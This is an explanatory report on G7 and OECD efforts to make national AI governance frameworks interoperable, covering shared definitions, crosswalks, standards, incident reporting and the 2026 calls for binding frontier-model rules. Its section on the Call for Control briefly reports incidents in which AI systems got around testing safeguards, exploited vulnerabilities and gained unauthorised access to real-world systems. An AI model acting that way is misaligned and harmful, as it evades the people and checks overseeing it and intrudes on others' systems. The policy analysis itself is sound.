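# Interoperability of national AI governance frameworks as a G7 and OECD goal

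## What interoperability means and how it became a G7 and OECD goal

Different national AI governance frameworks are interoperable when companies and regulators can use the terms, evidence or assessments prepared for one regime under another, while each country keeps its own law. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part) adopted interoperability as a goal for AI governance in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, does much of the technical work. The effort depends on voluntary commitments because the G7 cannot legislate and the OECD's main AI text is a recommendation.

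### Three terms and one example

A company that sells the same software for screening job applicants in Japan, the EU and the United States faces different rules in each. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes few duties on it. According to One Asia Lawyers (2026), in the law-firm newsletter *グローバルビジネスと人権*, only one of the law's 28 articles in effect addresses companies, and the law sets no penalties. Government guidelines supplement it. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and attaches binding duties to it. In the United States, the company would probably base its work on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and monitor state laws.

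Harmonisation would replace these three sets of rules with one. The company would prepare a single file, which would pass or fail everywhere. Mutual recognition would keep the three laws, but one jurisdiction would legally commit to accepting another's assessment or approval as sufficient. If the United States made this commitment to the EU, the company could use its European approval to sell in the United States.

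Interoperability requires less of governments than either. The company tests its software for bias to satisfy the European rules, using steps and terms that a Japanese or American official recognises. It can then reuse the tests and add whatever else the other regime requires. It must still deal with three authorities, none of which has promised to accept the result. The company avoids duplicating work, which is useful but much less valuable than market access.

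The G7 and the OECD try to make countries' definitions, risk management and reporting compatible. Definitions come first because countries can use the same term for different rules. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, Hiroki Habuka's commentary on the 2023 G7 texts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives an example. All G7 members agreed that AI policy should be "risk-based". Under the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, that meant sorting systems into four categories according to their purpose and user. Under the NIST framework, it means estimating how severe and how probable a harm would be for each system. A company could satisfy one test and still know little about how it would do under the other. Risk management covers the steps a developer takes to find and reduce harms, and reporting covers what it then discloses and in what form.

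### The precedent in data policy

Japan had already tried this approach with cross-border data. At Davos in 2019, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed "Data Free Flow with Trust" for countries with different rules on privacy, security, government access and intellectual property. Under the proposal, data useful to business and society would flow freely between them, and governments would ensure trust in those protections. G20 leaders backed the idea in Osaka that June, and Britain and Germany repeated it during their G7 presidencies in 2021 and 2022.

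For four years, governments mostly repeated the idea. Habuka points out in his CSIS commentary that by 2023 they still had no specific framework for working together on it. That April the G7's digital ministers agreed to create one, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, and it was established under the OECD in December, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a white-paper chapter on international strategy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Its expected tasks were modest and practical, such as making national rules easier to look up and drafting model contract clauses.

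The AI work adopted the method of the data work, in which governments accept that their laws will continue to differ, look for tools that work across the differences, and ask the OECD to run them. Both projects also began with the same ministerial declaration, made at Takasaki on 30 April 2023, which covers data in Annex 1 and AI interoperability in Annex 5.

The AI annex does not include one part of the data model, an undertaking close to mutual recognition. Privacy law already had one. In January 2019 the EU and Japan each formally found the other's data protection adequate, and personal data has moved between them on that basis since.

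### From the OECD's principles to the 2023 action plan

The OECD supplied the common vocabulary. In May 2019, its Council adopted the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five principles for those who build and operate AI (inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability) and five recommendations to governments. The G20 drew on them for its own AI principles a month later. The OECD principles are not binding, but they gave officials from very different legal systems a text to cite and a definition of an AI system that legislators have since borrowed.

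OECD ministers revised the principles in May 2024 with generative AI in mind. They added language on misinformation and environmental sustainability, asked for ways to override, repair or safely retire systems that threaten harm, and put more emphasis on responsible business conduct throughout a system's life. Most relevant to interoperability, the recommendation on policy environments now calls for an "interoperable" environment and urges jurisdictions to work together towards it. The 2019 text had used the word for datasets and technical standards, but not for governance. The goal therefore entered the OECD principles a year after the G7 adopted it.

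The G7's founding document for the goal is the five-paragraph Annex 5, the Action Plan for Promoting Global Interoperability between Tools for Trustworthy AI. In it, the G7 (2023) ministers resolved to support international technical standards by making them better known, helping more people take part in writing them, and encouraging their adoption. They planned a workshop on interoperability between governance frameworks and on tools such as risk-management frameworks and auditing. They also welcomed work with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI on shared metrics, and hoped to persuade emerging economies to accept the OECD principles.

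The ministers' goal covers tools, not national law. Habuka, writing for CSIS, stresses that the 2023 statements "do not attempt to harmonize" members' approaches and that the ministers expressly allowed those approaches to vary. Certification, the most likely route to mutual recognition, appears in the plan only as a topic for the workshop. Habuka also notes that the ministers did not explain how standards would connect to law. This matters for the applicant-screening company because an international standard saves a business little if national regulations and liability rules do not match it.

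### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks after the Takasaki meeting and about six months after the release of ChatGPT. They directed their ministers to open talks on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process.

On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders issued 11 Guiding Principles for organisations developing advanced AI, along with a voluntary Code of Conduct that sets out more detailed actions for each principle. On 1 December, G7 ministers completed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the leaders endorsed five days later. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, 2024) describes the framework's four parts: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI; the Guiding Principles, now extended to everyone who handles AI and with a twelfth principle on responsible use; the Code of Conduct; and joint projects,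 for example on labelling AI-generated content.

The 11 actions, which CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists on a resource page that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, maintains, ask a developer to do the following:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).
2. Watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release.
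3. Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information on risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security controls.
7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses global challenges such as climate and health.
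10. Help develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Protect data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

An outsider could in principle check some items on the list, such as whether a company published a report on its model's limits, but has no clear way to judge whether the company gave enough priority to global challenges. The framework covers "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no threshold of computing power or capability to define them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa read this as room to adapt as the technology changes. It also means that two developers can correctly apply the Code to different sets of models.

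In their CSIS report, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe two ways the voluntary Code could make binding national laws more compatible. The first is through practice: companies may treat the Code as good practice or write it into contracts, and courts may consult it in liability cases. The second is through legislation: lawmakers may cite the Code or copy its content into national rules, so that laws written separately come to resemble each other. Japan did something similar when it built the Guiding Principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, though those are also voluntary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw another opportunity in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. They thought the Code's main weakness was that it was not specific enough to be useful guidance. David Boling of the consultancy Eurasia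 Group, quoted in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI* (2024), thought the process "rather incremental" and took it as a sign that Japan wants to influence how other countries regulate.

### Who carries the work

The G7 has no permanent secretariat, and its presidency changes hands every January. Continuity has to come from elsewhere.

Most of the work on interoperability comes from the OECD. Canada and France led the creation of a separate body, the Global Partnership on AI, which started in 2020 as a forum where governments and experts ran practical projects. In July 2024 its members and the OECD's agreed to merge their AI work into one partnership under the same name, with the OECD principles as its basis and all countries on an equal footing. Expert centres in Canada, France and Japan continue to support it. The merger brought the principles, the partnership and the Hiroshima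 reporting framework together at the OECD, and it let countries outside the OECD take part in officials' discussions of them.

Japan also promoted the goal through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched at an OECD ministerial meeting on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 it had 66 members, and a parallel Partners' Community had 38 companies and other organisations. The group has grown quickly, but members support "the spirit" of the process and take on no duty to change their rules, so its size is better evidence of goodwill than of converging regimes.

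The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an entirely voluntary Action Plan in Tokyo on 16 March, with five lines of work. Four are workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework, seminars on governance, exchanges of examples of AI in use, and training. The fifth is a "group study on interoperability", in which volunteers compare the Hiroshima texts with their own frameworks. Japan's communications ministry leads the study with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Singapore and Japan intend to map the Code of Conduct against the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The school will map the reporting framework against the way schools run and accredit themselves. In much of the plan's annex, companies describe things they already do.

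### What three presidencies added

The Code of Conduct still lacked a monitoring mechanism when Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024. In March, ministers asked for tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that sign up to it. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The G7 agreed on the final version in December, and the reporting framework opened in February 2025.

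Canada's presidency in 2025 turned to AI adoption. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity", which included a challenge to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap for bringing it into smaller firms. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, complained that the discussions mostly left out the governance of the most capable models, an odd omission for the group that had pioneered the Code. They thought the G7 could easily have made progress by arranging joint research on testing dangerous capabilities, sharing intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and coordinating company disclosures that built on the Code. They conceded that the summit followed a wider turn among governments from safety towards innovation and competition.

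The complaint is accurate about the leaders' summit, although the leaders did not drop the Hiroshima work. Their roadmap drew on it "to foster trust". The December meeting in Montréal confirmed that the emphasis had nevertheless shifted. There, the G7 (2025) ministers presented a toolkit for businesses that deploy AI, especially small ones, and encouraged the OECD to help users understand the published reports. They credited the reporting framework with "facilitating user trust" and no longer used the Italian presidency's word, "monitoring".

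The G7 returned to interoperability in 2026, under France's presidency. In Paris on 29 May, G7 ministers commended a revised reporting framework and acknowledged the work of the three previous presidencies (G7, 2026). They issued a shared vocabulary for degrees of AI "openness", a small addition to common definitions. They also announced discussions on how frameworks for assessing AI risk compare, which are to include the OECD and members of an international network for AI measurement and evaluation.

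### From "interoperability" to "coherence"

The 2023 action plan uses "interoperability" or "interoperable" in its title and in all five paragraphs. The Paris declaration does not contain the word "interoperability". In 2026 the ministers described the reporting framework as a platform "to advance coherence across AI risk assessment, reporting and mitigation assessment approaches", and said the planned discussions were aimed at "improving mutual understanding and comparability".

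The goal became narrower and less ambitious between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the ministers wanted to connect governance frameworks, a term broad enough to include regulation. In 2026 they wrote about methods of assessing and reporting risk, and aimed only for comparability. Interoperability requires comparability, but a reader can compare two companies' risk reports without any regulator accepting either as evidence. Comparable reports save the company with the applicant-screening software no work until an authority uses them.

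But the new wording does not show that the G7 gave up the goal. The first document is an annex on a single subject, while the second is a general declaration that also covers energy, small businesses and children's safety online. The vocabulary had begun to shift before Paris, since the Montréal ministers used "interoperable" only for privacy technologies. Ten weeks before Paris, the Friends Group had put a study on interoperability into its plan, under that name, with a G7 government among the leaders. The Code of Conduct and the reporting framework stayed in place. The change in American AI policy in 2025 is an obvious possible cause of the new wording, but the ministers did not explain their choice.

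## The case for linking national rules through shared terms, standards and crosswalks

The G7 countries regulate AI in very different ways. The EU passed one statute for all industries, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan left most of the work to the agencies that already supervised each sector. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), Japan's approach includes updating more than 10,000 older rules that require paper documents, on-site inspections or staff present in person. A treaty copied from the EU's AI Act would not change those rules, while European regulators would have nothing to enforce under a treaty modelled on Japan's programme. Supporters of interoperability conclude that a single common law is not achievable for now.

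Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries and sell in several of them, so Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that interoperable rules there would spare companies duplicate compliance costs, though they don't estimate the saving. The OECD's expert group on AI risk goes further, arguing that incompatible frameworks make trustworthy AI more complex and costly to put into practice, "and therefore less effective and less enforceable". For example, a safety team that rewrites one assessment in three formats has less time for other assessments. The group wanted frameworks aligned before governments built them into mandatory standards, since a draft is easier to change than a law. Shared definitions and comparison tables can help at that stage because any country can adopt them without first changing its legal system.

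Industry also supports the goal, though perhaps a different version of it. BSA (2023), a trade association for business-software companies, applauded the G7 leaders for committing to "common rules", although the leaders had not promised them. Companies that want one set of rules will find a crosswalk disappointing, because it only matches clauses between separate sets.

### How far the G7's rules already overlap

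Habuka and Socol de la Osa tested whether the Code of Conduct could link the G7 members' rules. They described how each jurisdiction governs AI, looked for the documents closest to the Code in structure and function, and matched sections of them to the Code's actions. They used the EU in place of France, Germany and Italy. For Canada they used a voluntary code on generative AI with six headings, from accountability to robustness, and for Japan the AI Guidelines for Business. For Britain they used *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a guide the government issued before its 2023 AI summit. For the United States they used several texts, including the NIST AI RMF and the commitments that companies such as Google and OpenAI made to the White House.

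The comparison found a large overlap between the members' documents and called it "a high degree of interoperability", but it supports only the narrower claim that the documents deal with the same subjects. Of the main texts compared, only the EU's was a binding law in force, and an article with penalties counts as a match for a suggestion without them. Some of the overlap was also deliberate, since the Code's drafters built on existing national policies and Japan's guidelines copy the Hiroshima principles.

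The comparison describes the rules as of 2024, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order on AI that Habuka and Socol de la Osa treated as central to American policy. They also acknowledge that the Code leaves unclear which systems count as "advanced" and that existing shared vocabularies do not resolve this.

### One definition, several scopes

The most widely copied shared term is the definition of an AI system. OECD members approved a revised version in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it. The definition has these elements:

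- The system is machine-based.
- It has objectives. A developer may have stated them explicitly, or they may be implicit, for example because the system picked them up from training data.
- It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence a physical or virtual environment.
- Systems differ in how autonomous they are and in how far they adapt after deployment.

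The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives" and did not mention inference or content. The revision added systems that generate text or images, and systems whose goals nobody wrote down.

EU legislators used almost the same words as the OECD in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. They moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main clause, so that an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a necessary condition and adaptiveness as optional. California's legislature adopted a definition close to the OECD's in 2024, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights contains another. The OECD's glossary of AI terms also lists the NIST AI RMF among the frameworks that adopt the OECD definition,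 refer to it or depart from it only slightly. But NIST adapted the 2019 wording, which lacks the word "infers".

In Europe, the Commission calls the capacity to infer an indispensable condition of being an AI system, and it lists software that falls outside the definition because it infers too little or not at all. The list includes spreadsheets, chess programs that search through moves by fixed rules, and forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature. It also includes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, a category for which the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression. The Commission suggests that established use over many years is one sign that software falls outside the definition. Yet it places early expert systems for medical diagnosis inside the definition, but a few pages later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

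Suppose the company from the previous section ranks job applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI that estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted set of facts. The Commission's examples of AI outputs include recommending a candidate to hire, but it also names logistic regression in a paragraph about exclusions. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the exclusion covers regression only when it is used to speed up optimisation, and that the law still applies to regression used to make decisions about people. This is the more natural reading, because the Commission contrasts improving a system's computing performance with adjusting how it decides. But the company has some room to argue that its system falls under a separate exclusion for systems that a "basic statistical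 learning rule" could match.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until then, the company could know that its system counts as AI under NIST's definition but be unsure whether it does under the EU's, even though both definitions derive from the same OECD text.

### Comparing how frameworks manage risk

The OECD took a similar approach to procedures. It built a generic process with four steps: define the system's scope and context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. It then compared the leading risk frameworks with this process and noted where their scope, audience and requirements differed. *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (OECD, 2023) concluded that the frameworks follow a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process.

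Much of the disagreement is about names. The first step in managing risk is "define" for the OECD, "map" for NIST and "scope" in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. But the frameworks also differ in what they count as risk. The OECD notes in its glossary that risk covers both good and bad outcomes for NIST and ISO 31000, but only harm under the EU's AI Act. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also count harm that a company is linked to through its suppliers and customers. A risk register written for NIST might therefore list faster hiring as an opportunity, whereas a European authority would look for harm to applicants and their rights.

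According to the OECD's *Steering AI's Future*, most of the differences lie in the "govern" step, which covers how an organisation runs and supervises its risk management. This makes interoperability harder in one respect, because laws attach liability to named people and organisations, and companies record who they are as part of governance.

The 2026 *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* opens its first step, on policies and management systems, with a table of matching provisions from 18 frameworks. The table directs companies to Articles 9(1) to 9(3) and 17(1) of the EU AI Act and Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. For the United States, it lists "Govern", one of the four functions of the NIST framework. For Singapore's AI Verify, it lists items 1.1.1 to 9.6.3. Entries this broad work as an index, but the OECD warns that the table is "not an equivalency framework" because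 the scope and nature of the expectations vary.

The EU and the United States also tried this approach through their Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021. In December 2022 the council agreed a Joint Roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, which covered shared terminology, cooperation on standards and measurement tools, and joint tracking of AI risks. Experts from both sides produced a draft list of 65 terms in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. The council did not meet in 2025, when the two governments were negotiating over tariffs instead, and the roadmap lost the forum that directed it. The OECD definition has lasted better because legislators copied it into statutes, which stay in force whether or not officials continue to meet.

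### One row of a crosswalk

A crosswalk compares two documents clause by clause. NIST publishes a collection of crosswalks for its AI RMF, some written by NIST with foreign governments and others by outside bodies. Two cover Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* lists definitions of terms such as "valid" and "reliable" alongside Japan's guiding principles, and *Crosswalk 2* compares the main concepts. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, outside contributors must map the AI RMF to a freely available resource, represent the AI RMF accurately and include no advertising. NIST staff check that submissions meet these conditions, but they don't promise that a company that satisfies one document also satisfies the other.

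NIST publishes a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that uses the standard's final draft. One row matches NIST's outcome Govern 1.4 with ISO clauses 6.1.2 on risk assessment, and 6.1.3 and 8.3 on risk treatment. Under Govern 1.4, the organisation establishes its risk management process through transparent policies, procedures and other controls, based on its own risk priorities.

The hiring-software company has already written its policies for American customers, so it can use the crosswalk row to compare them with those three clauses. It will find some gaps. Clause 6.1.3 requires a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has chosen and justifies what it has included and left out. Clause 8.3 requires the company to carry out its treatment plan and check that the plan works. The NIST outcome doesn't explicitly require either. Even so, the company already has a risk process,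 a set of priorities and probably most of the supporting records.

The company then uses the OECD's table to find the matching EU rule, Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system throughout the system's life. The company can reuse its method and many of its findings, but its own priorities no longer determine which risks it must address. It must consider risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the software against metrics it set in advance.

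The row in the crosswalk also covers only Article 9, and the company has other duties under the Act. It must meet quality requirements for its training data, write technical documentation in the form the Act prescribes, make the software keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it and override its results. It must assess the software against the Act's requirements, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. After release, it must monitor performance and report serious incidents.

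### What an ISO certificate covers

The company might instead get certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor would examine its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk procedures and internal reviews that govern its AI work. If these meet the standard, the company receives a certificate that customers in many countries recognise. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it doesn't establish that a particular hiring tool is accurate or treats applicants fairly.

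ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, partly because EU law regulates the particular tool. The standard also does not by itself give rise to the Act's presumption of compliance. A company can rely on that presumption if its system follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for that purpose. A company can use it to organise much of the quality management system the Act requires, but must then show separately that it has met the Act's own terms.

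Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the Act through a joint committee. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) described that work as still in progress in February. It also discussed a survey of who takes part in the committee, which had 195 eligible participants. That is a small group, given that its drafts could in practice decide what counts as compliance across the EU. The certified company will have little to add if the European standards stay close to the ISO ones, but it will need a second set of procedures if they diverge. Divergence would create the problem described in the OECD's *Steering AI's Future*, which warns that a proliferation of incompatible standards raises compliance costs.

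### A common form for incidents

Shared terms also matter after an AI system is released, when regulators want to learn about failures in other countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights, legally protected labour and intellectual property rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

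In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework built on these definitions. It has 29 criteria, including the severity of the harm, the people affected and the kind of AI model involved. Seven are mandatory and cover basic facts about the event. Keeping the mandatory part short makes the framework easier to adopt, but it also means that two countries using it are guaranteed to have only those seven answers in common.

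The OECD framework is voluntary, and no regulator has to accept reports that follow it. The Commission has come closest to using it. When it consulted on guidance for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act in September 2025, it said it aimed to align the guidance with the framework. The Act's categories of harm are similar, but its threshold is higher. Harm to health or property must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The wrongful rejection of an applicant could be recorded in an OECD-style database without having to be reported in the EU, unless it breached EU law that protects fundamental rights. A shared form would let a regulator sort foreign reports quickly, but the regulator would still have to decide which ones met its own test.

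### Reusing evidence without recognition

Opponents of this method can accept all these points and still object that matching provisions does not create mutual recognition, because a European authority is free to disregard every match NIST lists.

Supporters reply that gathering the evidence behind a clause costs more than writing it. Suppose the company has tested its software on past applications and recorded how often it recommends men and women, and applicants from different ethnic groups. American employers have long judged such results by the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The AI Act contains no such threshold, so passing the American test does not establish compliance in Europe. But the company can analyse the same selection rates again by whatever measure a European authority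 prefers, and use a crosswalk to find which requirement they help to meet.

This reply works well for tests, data records and descriptions of how a system works. It is weaker for approvals, appointments and signatures, which have legal effect only under the law that requires them. The "govern" step, where the OECD found most of the differences, includes many of these. The reply also assumes that the measurements will be accepted. As the OECD acknowledges, agreed metrics for qualities such as explainability and safety may not yet exist, and certificates issued under different standards would also have to become interoperable.

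The company also bears the risk of a bad match. For hiring software, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. A European authority may therefore not examine the reused evidence until long after the product has gone on sale, perhaps because a rejected applicant has complained.

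## The cases for binding common rules and for national discretion

Several governments argued in 2026 that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need common minimum duties and an international body to oversee them. These models could do harm that a regulator could not undo afterwards, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. By contrast, if hiring software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can complain and a regulator can order the company to fix the product. The US government has argued since 2025 that countries should make their own rules because international ones slow innovation. Both positions challenge the G7's approach of linking national rules through voluntary tools.

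### Why compatible rules may not be enough

A developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access in many more, so the model may harm people whose government had no say in its release. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders signed in September 2026, refers to recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

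Compatible rules do not solve this problem if they are all too weak. Suppose Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom each required developers to report whether a model could help make a biological weapon, using the same definition, test and form. A developer whose model failed the test could report the failure, meet its duty in all three countries and release the model anyway. A common minimum duty would also set a test result beyond which the developer could not release the model.

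One country could impose that limit alone, but developers might then move to a country without it, so governments may hesitate to go first. According to *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that his country would not go it alone on comprehensive AI regulation.

The threat that companies will relocate is weaker for rules on sales than for rules on development. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so a developer escapes the Act only by giving up European customers. But a company can train a model and use it internally for months before selling it, and European regulators have little power over that work if it happens elsewhere. The argument for common rules is therefore strongest for training and internal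 use.

Supporters of binding rules also doubt that voluntary statements can be trusted. In the Hiroshima AI Process, developers describe their own practices in a questionnaire. Da Mota and colleagues, three researchers at Canadian policy institutes, point out that a company gets the same recognition for completing it even if its answers are false or its risk management is poor. They proposed that governments make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and that a council drawn from different sectors assess the reports. As they acknowledge, neither measure would bind states. Compulsory reports can also be wrong, and assessors may miss the errors if they cannot examine the model.

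### The Call for Control and the technology stability board

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed it, as had the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21 the next day, and the statement remained open to others.

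Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the first list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and China were missing, but cautioned that a government may agree with the principle without signing.

The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and should give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
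- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

These requests are weaker than their wording suggests. The leaders called for "mandatory" testing, but they directed the request to companies and did not promise laws to require it. They asked UN members only to explore creating an institution. Still, they identified a function that the Hiroshima process lacks, bringing governments together when a model reaches a specified level of capability.

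Canada was considering a more specific body, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Solomon said on 22 September that he had spoken with G7 counterparts about it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The week before, Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, had said that a body similar to that board would make sense.

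The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which agree on standards and review one another's progress. It also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators hold those banks to stricter requirements. A similar list of frontier models would settle which systems count as "advanced", a question the Hiroshima Code of Conduct leaves open.

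But the Financial Stability Board's decisions are not legally binding, and it does not inspect individual banks. Solomon's board, which is modeled on it, would need more power to examine each company's product before release, and still more to block a release. A board that only coordinated national evaluators would be easier to create, but it would still be a form of interoperability, though one with a permanent staff.

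### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Governments, companies and research groups signed the same text, which the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The fullest list of governments is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The main commitments are as follows:

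- The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
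- Governments recognise that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- The signatories will share information on serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Paris Call's commitment on shutdown mechanisms applies before release, when foreign regulators have the most difficulty reaching developers. Other passages give developers more latitude. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. They will also comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. A developer in a country without such standards would have nothing to comply with, so the Paris Call does not create the common minimum that supporters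 of binding rules want.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the declaration lacks teeth. The article also notes the absence of shared risk limits. The declaration's text supports this criticism, since it specifies no danger level at which a developer must stop, no penalty and no inspector. CeSIA wanted much more, having helped organise an appeal in 2025 for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

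The published versions of the declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both list companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but only the Canadian version lists the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian text, the French and Dutch texts include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results.

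Among G7 countries, Germany, Italy and the United States were missing from all the Paris Call lists. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions and that Google and Meta did not sign. Canada was the only G7 country to sign both autumn declarations. Germany appeared only on the Call for Control, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom only on the Paris Call.

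### The case for national discretion

Supporters of national discretion argue that no one knows much about which AI rules work. If countries try different rules, they can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a mistake in a common rule affects all of them. Treaties also take years to negotiate and amend, and a limit on the most capable models could be out of date before it took effect. American officials add that rules that slow US developers could help China take the lead.

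In an executive order of 23 January 2025, President Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". He told agencies to review their actions under President Biden's AI order and withdraw any that conflicted with the new policy. He also asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days.

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised the cost of European digital laws to American companies. He also suggested that governments be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, since it may want rules that protect it from competitors. Dozens of governments, including China's, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

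Vance's suspicion is relevant to the June 2026 G7 summit. According to Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, the most powerful AI companies came to the summit saying that frontier AI needs global rules. Several of them later signed the Paris Call. But rules limited to frontier models would apply mainly to those companies and exempt most smaller competitors. The suspicion is more plausible for broad licensing rules, because a large company can absorb their fixed costs more easily than a start-up can.

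In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre remained responsible for testing models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. The department also directed it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

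In the AI Action Plan, which followed in July, the White House named the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks, and complained that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct". It did not single out the Hiroshima Code, but the description fits it. At the UN Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

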